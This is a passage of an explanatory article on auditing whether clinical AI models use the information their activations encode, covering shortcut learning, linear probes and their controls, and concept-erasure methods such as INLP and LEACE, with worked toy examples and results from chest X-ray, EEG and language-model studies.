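# Auditing whether clinical AI models use the clinical information they encode

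## What it means for a clinical model to encode information and to use it

Clinical AI models turn medical data, such as radiographs, brain recordings or doctors' notes, into a diagnosis, a risk score or a draft report. Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which usually contain more information than the output depends on. The purpose of an audit of information use is to find out which of this information affects the output. The main worry is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere.

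A hospital might X-ray its sicker patients on one scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of every film. A model trained on the hospital's films to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall, could encode both the sign of fluid and the mark but use only the mark to answer. It would then miss an effusion on a film without the mark, even though its activations encoded the sign of fluid.

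*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) documents a real failure that may be of this kind. Kale and Bajwa tested five vision-language models, which take an image and text together and answer in text, on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest films. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, missed all 432 effusions and all 432 cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). In the pneumothorax cases, it often described the signs of a collapsed lung and then denied them. Kale and Bajwa then trained a probe, a small separate predictor, to find pneumothorax in the model's activations. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand, the probe ranked a positive film above a negative one 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. In its own answers, the model again missed all 432 cases.

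They did not probe for effusion, so it is unknown whether the model also encoded that sign. They also describe the pneumothorax finding as "suppressed at the output", which a probe cannot establish, and they concede in their limitations section that the probe does not show what the model uses.

### From image to answer

A classifier that detects effusion receives a radiograph as a grid of brightness values. The first layer combines neighbouring values into a new list of numbers, the next layer combines those, and so on, often through dozens of layers. Each list is the model's activation at that layer for that radiograph. Researchers often divide such a network into a feature extractor, which produces the last list, and a head, which turns that list into a score. The head typically multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and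 1. If the score passes a threshold, the output is "effusion". A number with a weight of zero in the head has no effect on the score, however informative it is about the patient.

In a vision-language model, an image encoder usually converts the film into activations, a connecting module passes them to a language model, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. The language model then computes a score for every word that could come next. For a yes-or-no question, an auditor can compare the scores of "Yes" and "No" directly.

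Information from the image can fade at any point along this route, and the language model also has tendencies learned from its text training. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows this with non-medical pictures altered so that the number of things to count differs from the familiar one. In 62.5% of the cases where the larger of two Qwen models gave the familiar, wrong number, a probe on an intermediate layer had assigned the correct count a probability above 50%.

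### Scoring the answers

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. Accuracy, the share of right answers, depends on how common the disease is. If 5 films in 100 show an effusion, a program that always answers "no" has 95% accuracy, 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model that never flags a patient can still have an AUROC above 0.5. In Kale and Bajwa's test, Qwen's yes-versus-no score for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.586, but the model's sensitivity was zero. High sensitivity can also mislead. Another model, MedGemma-4B, caught 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but wrongly flagged about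 68% of the films without it.

### Encoded and used

A model encodes a piece of information if a simple, separate predictor can recover it from the model's activations. The model uses the information if changing it, while holding the rest fixed as far as possible, changes the output in a consistent way. Use therefore depends on what the network does with the activations afterwards, as well as on what they contain.

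A model can encode information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that activations may carry leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In one example from *MedProb* (2026), the model correctly answered a question about an image of lung tissue in one sentence, but a linear probe on its activations got the answer wrong. The model must have encoded the information in a form that this probe could not decode.

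The word "consistent" in the definition of use matters. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology vision-language model in which a probe direction separates films with and without pleural effusion at an AUROC of 0.776. On films without an effusion, they shifted the activations both ways along that direction and measured the score of the word for the finding. Subtracting the direction lowered the score by 2.01. Adding it should have raised the score but lowered it by 3.20. With the same procedure for "pacemaker", subtracting lowered the score by 2.18 and adding raised it by 5.86, as expected if the model uses the information. The effusion result is harder to interpret, since any large disturbance to the activations might have lowered the score.

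### A model with two numbers

The difference is easiest to see in a model small enough to work by hand. Let its activation consist of two numbers. The effusion sign, h1, is +1 if the film shows fluid and −1 if it does not, and for simplicity it is never wrong. The scanner mark, h2, is +1 if the mark is present and −1 if it is absent. Of 1,000 films at the training hospital, 500 show an effusion, and the mark agrees with the effusion sign on 90% of films in each half. The correlation is then the average of h1 × h2:

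0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The head gives h1 a weight of 0 and h2 a weight of 1, so the model predicts "effusion" whenever the mark is present. It correctly identifies 450 of the 500 effusions and correctly rules out effusion in 450 of the 500 other films. A probe on the activations recovers the effusion sign perfectly, since it only has to read h1. The table shows the same model's results, with no changes to the model, at two other hospitals.

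| Hospital | Correlation of mark and effusion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Model's AUROC | Probe's AUROC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model was trained | 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mark unrelated to disease | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Relation reversed | −0.8 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Intervening on the two numbers shows that the model's head uses only h2, although the model encodes both. Flipping h2 alone changes the answer on all 1,000 films, while flipping h1 alone changes none.

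Training can produce such a head even when a perfect sign is available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same problem, using three kinds of input: a feature that determines the label, a shortcut that agrees with it 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. They made the shortcut ten times larger in scale, to imitate a cue that networks learn early. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy fell below 40% when they reversed the shortcut's relation to the label. Standard training tends towards the smallest weights that separate all the training examples with some margin. A large cue needs only a small weight, and the model can fit the tenth of the examples where the shortcut is wrong by memorising their noise. Hermann, Mobahi and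 colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, likewise found that nonlinear networks can rely more on a cue that is easy to extract than on one that predicts the label better.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set of chest films in which 75% of the films with pneumothorax contained a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, compared with 25% of the films without pneumothorax. Their classifier's AUROC was 0.995 on test films where drain and disease went together and 0.23 where they did not. They then rescaled the scores separately for films with and without a drain, without changing the network, and both figures became 0.73. Drain status alone could have raised one figure only by lowering the other, so the original score must have carried some information about the pneumothorax itself. The test set had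 only 100 films, though ten training runs gave similar results. A model can use information to a greater or lesser degree, and unlike the toy model, this classifier seems to have relied slightly on the disease and heavily on the drain.

### What each combination means for a patient

Information that a model encodes may be clinically relevant or not, and the model may use it or not.

| | The model uses it | The model encodes it but does not use it |
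|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant (the effusion sign) | The answer rests on evidence from the patient's own body and has a fair chance of holding up at another hospital. | The patient can get a false all-clear although the evidence reached the model. |
| Clinically irrelevant (the scanner mark) | The result depends on where and how someone took the film. Errors fall on patients whose mark and disease disagree. | No effect on today's answers. A new head, trained on data where the mark predicts the label, could start using it. |

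The relevant information may also be missing from the activations, perhaps because the image was too coarse or because training never rewarded the network for extracting it. The patient's disease goes unreported, just as it does when a model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, but the developer faces a very different problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on composite pictures with an easy cue in the top half and the true class in the bottom half. When the cue matched the class perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group of test pictures whose halves disagreed. Where the bottom half held a digit or a piece of clothing, a simple predictor could still recover the true class from the activations, and retraining the head alone would repair most of the damage.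 This was not true for photographs of cars and trucks under a perfect correlation, where the network had apparently learned much less about the harder bottom half.

The evidence is less settled on whether a new head is enough for medical models. Kina and Petersen concluded that the head was the main problem in their drain experiment. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, often found little to gain from retraining the head on a large public set of chest X-rays, and inferred that the models already weighted their features correctly. Kina and Petersen had deliberately built a strong drain correlation into their data, which may explain much of the difference.

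A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with a disease, so it takes some care to distinguish information a model ignores from information it never encoded. If we remove h1 from the toy model, leaving only the scanner mark, a probe for effusion still reaches an AUROC of 0.90 at the training hospital, because the mark correlates with the disease there. Kale and Bajwa found the same problem with chest drains. For Lingshu-7B, a model that does detect most pneumothoraces, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when they excluded positive films that showed a drain.

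### Why a test at the same hospital cannot settle the matter

A second model could use the effusion sign instead of the scanner mark but misclassify one film in ten. At the training hospital, it would find 450 of 500 effusions and clear 450 of 500 other films, as the toy model does, so the two would have identical accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. At a hospital where the mark is unrelated to effusion, the second model would still be 90% accurate, while the toy model, which relies on the mark, would drop to 50%.

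Holding back some of the hospital's own films for testing does not help, because those films share the correlation. Any validation data with the same bias will give overly optimistic results, a risk that *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate biopsies, raises about slide scanners. Splitting the test set by the mark would expose the toy model, since it is wrong on every film where mark and disease disagree, but somebody has to suspect the mark and record it first. Some cues are easy to overlook. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest films, the images from one scanner manufacturer have an "R" in the corner.

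### When using age or sex is legitimate

A scanner mark should not affect a diagnosis. Age and sex are harder to judge, because they can change the probability of disease before anyone looks at the film. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in films with an effusion as in films without. In a group of patients where 5% have an effusion, seeing the shadow raises the probability to about 17%. In an older group where 20% have one, the same shadow raises it to 50%. A model that did not use age would leave out information that a careful radiologist would want.

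*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women. A model can reasonably use sex to predict it, but one that relies on sex too heavily will miss the disease in men. The paper therefore counts the effect of such an attribute as a shortcut when it does not considerably improve performance but does affect fairness, meaning how evenly the model performs across groups of patients. It leaves the user to decide what counts as "considerably". In one experiment, the researchers removed X-rays from the training data until patients with an effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without, up from about 3 years. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.882 to 0.901, while performance became much less even across ages. The user would have to judge whether a gain of 0.019 is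 considerable, and the AUROC does not measure the accompanying loss of fairness.

Hermann and colleagues use a more formal measure of bias for their synthetic data. When two cues are correlated and neither is perfect, even an ideal classifier relies somewhat on the weaker one, so they subtract that ideal reliance from the model's and count only the difference as bias. In a clinic, the ideal reliance depends on the patients the model will serve, so reliance on age that suits one hospital may be excessive at another. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut.

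### The three steps of an audit

An audit first tests what information the model encodes, then alters that information and observes the output, and finally compares the effect with controls. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) follows this order for models that process electrical recordings of the brain. The paper trained probes for 63 standard features of these recordings, edited the activations to remove one feature at a time, and measured how much worse the model did at its clinical task. As controls, it repeated the edit with a randomly chosen part of the activation, with feature values shuffled between recordings, and with pure noise as the target. A feature counted as used only if it passed the probe test and removing it caused a statistically reliable loss in performance, larger than the loss from editing a randomly chosen part of the activation.

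## Reading information out of a model with probes

An audit first tests what a model encodes, usually with probes. The auditor fits these probes while the clinical model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change.

### Fitting a probe

To look for pleural effusion in a chest X-ray model, an auditor would take five steps.

1. Run every film through the model and save the activation at each layer.
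2. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups, keeping all of one patient's films in the same group.
3. For each layer, fit a linear probe on the training patients, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty by the score on the validation patients.
5. Score the chosen probe once, on the test patients.

Splitting the data by patient matters because two chest X-rays of one person show the same ribs and perhaps the same pacemaker, so a probe can recognise a patient whose label was in its training data. Public datasets do not always allow this split: in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) had to split photographs of blood cells by image because the datasets lacked consistent patient identifiers. Choosing the layer on validation patients also matters, because if several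 dozen layers are compared on the test patients, the best one scores highest partly by chance.

Most probes are logistic regressions. If h is the activation, the probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a list w, and a constant b. Its estimate of the probability of an effusion is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h is the same kind of weighted sum that a classifier's head computes. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

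−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the training films, with y = 1 for an effusion and y = 0 otherwise. The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong, and λ sets the price of large weights. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of models for electronic health records, searches for λ between 0.0001 and 10,000 by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the training data takes a turn as the validation set.

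A simpler probe needs no fitting. The difference-of-means direction is

u = (mean of h over films with an effusion) − (mean of h over films without)

and the score of a new film is u · h. In the toy model with two numbers, an effusion sign and a scanner mark with a correlation of 0.8, the two means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), so u = (2, 1.6). This direction separates the films perfectly, but it points almost as much towards the mark as towards the disease. A logistic probe with a light penalty would put nearly all its weight on the effusion sign. An auditor who later pushed the activations along u would change the toy model's answer through the mark, and might wrongly conclude that the model uses the effusion sign.

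### When the probe does the work itself

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it can also solve the task on its own. Suppose a probe is trained to detect dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart lies on the right side of the chest, and the model's activation holds two numbers. The first, h1, is +1 if the heart is on the unusual side of the picture and −1 if not. The second, h2, is +1 if the picture is a mirror image and −1 if not. The patient has dextrocardia when exactly one is +1, that is, when h1 × h2 = −1.

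If the four combinations are equally common in the test set, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn the multiplication and reach an AUROC of 1. The activations contain the separate pieces of information needed for the diagnosis, but the probe combined them, so its perfect score is no evidence that the model ever did.

A powerful probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech probes on a language model. Their control task gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random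 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes score about equally well on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, and Hewitt and Liang found that a well-chosen weight penalty or fewer training sentences worked similarly well. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular precaution at the time but did not reliably help.

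Other researchers dispute the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the activations themselves may make the random tags easy to learn, for instance by clearly identifying each word, so a high control score may not be due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task only memorises, which makes the task unlike real language. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply elsewhere. A clinical auditor has to choose what to use in place of the word, and the hospital is an obvious candidate.

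### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose an auditor pools 100 films from each of two hospitals, and 60 of the first hospital's films show an effusion but only 10 of the second's do. A probe that detects only which hospital a film came from could give all of the first hospital's films a high score. Those films include 60 of the 70 with an effusion and 40 of the 130 without one, so the probe's AUROC for effusion is 0.77, although it would be 0.5 within either hospital.

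Shuffling the labels across the whole pool would not reveal that this probe relies on the hospital. The shuffle also breaks the link between hospital and disease, so the control probe drops to 0.5 and the real one looks good by comparison. If the auditor shuffles labels only within each hospital, the link remains, the control probe also reaches 0.77, and the selectivity is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to language models, shuffling labels within each position in a chain of reasoning instead of within each hospital. The real probes beat the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. A second control gives everything at one position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can recognise the position itself.

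The source of a medical image is easy to read from a medical model. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier on chest X-ray embeddings (the final activations that a model passes on to other software) identified the scanner manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, and the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared the embeddings of tissue images with their 50 nearest neighbours. Cancer type affected which images were neighbours more than medical centre did in only one model, Virchow2. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the medical centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from nine of the ten models it tested.

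If a probe can read the source of the data from a model, the disease probe may rely on that source, but this does not prove that it does. The source labels may also be poor. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) had to use folder structure as a stand-in for the hospital, and cautions that high accuracy on this stand-in does not by itself establish that the hospital's identity has leaked.

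The more demanding check is to fit the probe on data from one source and test it on data from another. Sharma and Tapadiva did this for five types of white blood cell and 15 frozen encoders. On the source used for fitting, macro-F1, a score that averages performance over the cell types, was between 0.98 and 0.997. On three other sources it fell by 34–72%, and the encoder that ranked first on the original source ranked tenth on the source that differed most from it. The new activations may still encode the cell type despite such a fall. The main measurable change was a shift in the mean of each activation, which a linear probe cannot adjust for. Re-centring the activations, which required no new labels, raised macro-F1 by only 0.059 on average.

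### An untrained twin

A network with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can often read a good deal from an untrained model. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compared three copies of one network for brain scans: one trained on brain scans, one trained on CT scans and one with random weights. A probe could read the scanning site even from the copy with random weights, so finding the site in a trained copy is no evidence that training put it there.

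The gain over an untrained copy of the same model varies widely. In tests on brain recordings, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.836 with training and 0.835 without for one model and task, but 0.793 and 0.691 for another. Comparing against a single untrained copy may not be enough, since *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that two randomly initialized versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average.

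A model trained on non-medical data is a stricter baseline. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, tested RAD-DINO, which learned from about 880,000 chest X-rays, and DINOv2, a model of the same design and size that learned from ordinary pictures. On one large collection, probes for an enlarged heart reached an AUROC of 0.900 with RAD-DINO and 0.818 with DINOv2, so most of what the RAD-DINO probe could read did not depend on training with X-rays.

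### A signal lost inside the network

In that study, Muthyala and colleagues mainly examined the opposite failure, in which the film contains the evidence but the embedding does not. They tested five frozen vision transformers: RAD-DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches, computes an activation for each patch, and combines these into one summary activation for the whole image. Software built on a frozen model often receives only the summary.

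The researchers used three collections totaling 492,724 frontal chest X-rays. They made a small change to half of the images, at an unpredictable place in the central 70% of the image. The changes included dots, lines, patches of blur, and faint patterns that imitate lung disease. They then trained linear probes to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for three of the changes on one collection, with the range across the five models.

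| Change (share of image area) | Summary activation | Average of all patches | Patches at the change only | Raw pixels at the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 4 × 4 pixels (0.0015%) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 | 0.498 |
| Fine mesh, 32 × 32 pixels (0.098%) | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Vertical blur, 64 × 64 pixels (0.39%) | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 | 0.507 |

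The fine mesh, which imitates early scarring of the lung, is the clearest example of lost information. A linear probe on the pixels detects it every time when given its location, but a probe on the summary activation performs only slightly better than chance. The same summary activations supported AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.913 for enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

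Muthyala and colleagues attribute the loss to the step that combines the patches by averaging them. A 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares has 4,096 patches, so a change confined to one patch makes up about 1/4,096 of the average. Ordinary differences between people's chests affect the average far more. A frozen convolutional network, which also averages over the whole image, missed the small blurs too.

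There is some reason to doubt the near-perfect scores for the local patches, especially in the first row. A neural network trained on the exact window around the 4-pixel blur reached only 0.685. In a separate control, the researchers added changes at each model's lower input resolution, where 4 pixels cover more of the picture, and the probes could not detect a 4-pixel change from either the summary or the local patches. For changes of 16 and 32 pixels, the local probes scored 0.692–0.994 and the summary probes 0.505–0.895, a smaller gap than the original one. The methods section defines the local average only for altered films, so some of the original gap may come from averaging the clean films differently.

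A test on real lesions avoids that problem. It used 3,543 films on which radiologists had drawn boxes around calcifications, nodules and masses, with random regions of equal area from other films as negatives. Probes on the summary activation reached AUROCs of 0.562 to 0.862, and probes on the patches inside the box reached 0.899 to 0.991. When a probe on RAD-DINO's summary activation was used to identify whole films with a nodule, the AUROC was 0.854 for larger nodules and 0.611 for smaller ones. The random regions matched the boxes in size but not in position, so the local probe may have scored higher partly by recognising lung tissue. It was also given the lesion's location, which a system in use would not have.

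An audit of use cannot fix a model whose summary of a film does not encode the clinical sign. If a film with a nodule and the same film without it have the same summary, any head that uses only the summary will give the same answer for both. Erasing nodule information from the summary changes nothing, because it contains none. Steering can raise or lower every patient's score, but cannot pick out the patients who have a nodule. Retraining the head, which repaired many of the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, fails for the same reason. The developer has to give the head the patch activations or change the encoder.

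Behavioural tests can even make such a model look good. When Muthyala and colleagues added their changes to the test films, the most affected model's AUROC for the three diseases fell by an average of only 0.00126. They had expected a small drop, because an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs shows over a large area. An auditor who saw only this result could mistake the model's insensitivity to small details for robustness.

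### What a failed probe leaves open

That argument holds only if the information is absent, and a probe score of 0.5 doesn't prove that it is. In the dextrocardia example, every linear probe fails even though the two numbers together determine the diagnosis. Muthyala and colleagues used only linear probes on the embeddings, and they acknowledge that a non-linear head might recover some of the signal. Their result does settle the question for a linear head, because a linear probe trained to find the change is a linear head.

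Real models also store some clinical facts in forms that a linear probe fits poorly. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, found that one layer of Llama 3.3-70B represents a patient's age with a jump between 17 and 18. A linear probe for age in years would fit that layer badly, even though the layer clearly separates minors from adults. The exact shape is uncertain because they worked from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances. Most of the five models they studied represented age almost linearly at some other layer, which is a good reason to probe every layer.

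An auditor can narrow down why a probe failed. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* repeats every linear probe with a small neural network of 64 hidden units, and treats the linear score as a fair estimate if the network does no better. A probe on the raw input, like the one that found the mesh, shows whether the input contained the information. The auditor should also probe the patch activations before concluding that a sign is absent from the whole model.

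### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Belinkov attributes the problem to the probe being separate from the clinical model. The auditor trains the probe on activations from one layer of the already trained clinical model, and the clinical model's answer does not affect the probe's score. Replacing the weights in every later layer with random numbers would leave that score unchanged, so the probe cannot measure what those layers do with the information.

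Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models also encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

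Much of this information came from earlier training. The models started with word representations learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started ordinary models of the same design with random representations instead, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Clinical foundation models also learn from broad data before anyone gives them a diagnostic task. The models that started with random representations still retained some tense information, whether or not tense was useful in training. The researchers also inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this useless information.

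Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a model cannot use a sign that is missing from its activations. Intervention studies have had mixed results on whether models use the properties that probes can read. Belinkov describes one study in which using a probe to adjust a language model's activations improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing properties that probes could read easily did not always harm the model's predictions much.

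## Erasing information from a model's activations

To test whether a model uses a clinical sign that a probe can read, an auditor can remove the sign from the activations and run the rest of the model. If the answers get worse, the model may have been using the sign. This edit, called concept erasure, changes the activations so that a linear probe can no longer recover the chosen property, but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

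### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They erased a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from the last layer's activations and measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly. Their eraser, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
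2. Remove from every activation the part that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on the result. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common class, and otherwise return to step 2.

If the probe's weights are w, the second step replaces each activation h with

h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The new activation has w · h = 0, so the old probe gives every input the same score. One round rarely removes the property completely, because a new probe can still predict it from another direction. The table shows results for five properties. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any edit, and its activations have 768 dimensions.

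| Erased property | Probe accuracy before (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
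| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's last layer clearly encodes phrase boundaries, but erasing them did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much less clear. Elazar and colleagues count them among the properties that matter, but INLP removed nearly the whole activation to erase them, and removing that many random directions reduced accuracy almost as much.

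In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for erasing random directions. A finding that a model does not use a piece of information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

### LEACE and its guarantee

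*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) shows how to erase a property without removing hundreds of directions. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the property and every number in the activation. An eraser therefore only has to make the means equal, and for a yes-or-no property, removing one direction is enough.

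Many edits would equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. The auditor estimates three quantities from the fitting data: the mean activation μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the activation, and the covariance Σ_hz between the activation and the property. The edited activation is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

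Here W = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that covaries with the property, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. For a yes-or-no property, Σ_hz is a single list of numbers c, and the formula becomes

r(h) = h − [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / cᵀΣ⁻¹c] c

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the eraser.

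When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a probe could still do slightly better than always guessing the most common class. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where erasure damaged BERT's predictions most, which was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE.

A simpler eraser, spectral attribute removal (SAL), also equalises the means but ignores Σ. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and SAL to erase part of speech from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte, both without erasure and when they erased random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. They attribute the difference to SAL damaging other useful information, and note that they would have overestimated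 the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL.

### Controls for an erasure

Almost any edit to a network makes it perform somewhat worse, so auditors compare the drop in performance after erasure with the drop after control edits. The usual control erases a random subspace with as many dimensions as the real eraser removed. For another control, auditors shuffle the property's values among patients and fit the eraser to the shuffled values, which shows how much the fitting procedure alone lowers performance.

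Refitting a probe after the erasure checks whether the property is gone. This check needs patients not used to fit the eraser, because after LEACE, a linear probe refitted on the eraser's own fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. On new data, errors in the estimated covariances can leave some of the property readable.

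The auditor also needs to know whether the edit removed anything else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses separate validation probes to score an edit on completeness (how fully it transforms the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties). Elazar and colleagues instead gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the part of the model after the edit. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for the grammatical relation, so erasing it had probably removed other information too.

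### An audit of three EEG models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applies erasure to CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, three foundation models for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The five clinical tasks are recognising depression, recognising mental stress, staging sleep, classifying seizure types and detecting seizures. The 63 hand-designed features include the energy in a frequency band, the irregularity of the signal and the synchrony between electrodes. Each combination of model, task and feature is one unit, giving 945 units (3 × 5 × 63).

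For each unit, the researchers fitted a probe at each of the model's 12 layers and chose the layer where it did best on validation data. They counted a feature as encoded if the probe explained at least 4% of its variance, beat probes trained on shuffled values and on noise by a small margin, and passed two minor checks. They then erased the feature at the chosen layer and measured the loss in performance. The full criterion for use has four conditions:

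1. It was encoded on the validation data.
2. The 95% confidence interval for the loss on the test data lay above zero.
3. The loss remained statistically significant after correction for testing 63 features at once.
4. The loss was larger than the loss from erasing a random subspace.

Of the 945 units, 847 (89.6%) were encoded. Of all units, 648 (68.6%) were encoded and used, 199 (21.1%) were encoded but not used, and 98 (10.4%) were not encoded.

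The criterion is weaker than the list of controls suggests. Any excess over the random subspace, however small, satisfies the fourth condition. The random subspace also has one dimension for each of the feature's columns in the data, and that number can differ from the number of directions the real eraser removed. The researchers recorded the results for shuffled targets, noise targets and the refitted probe, but a feature could fail all three and still count as used. They computed the confidence intervals by resampling stretches of recording instead of patients. The 8,700 half-minute stretches in the sleep test set include many from the same sleepers, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

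The eraser is also a simplified one:

E(h) = h − U Uᵀ (h − μ)

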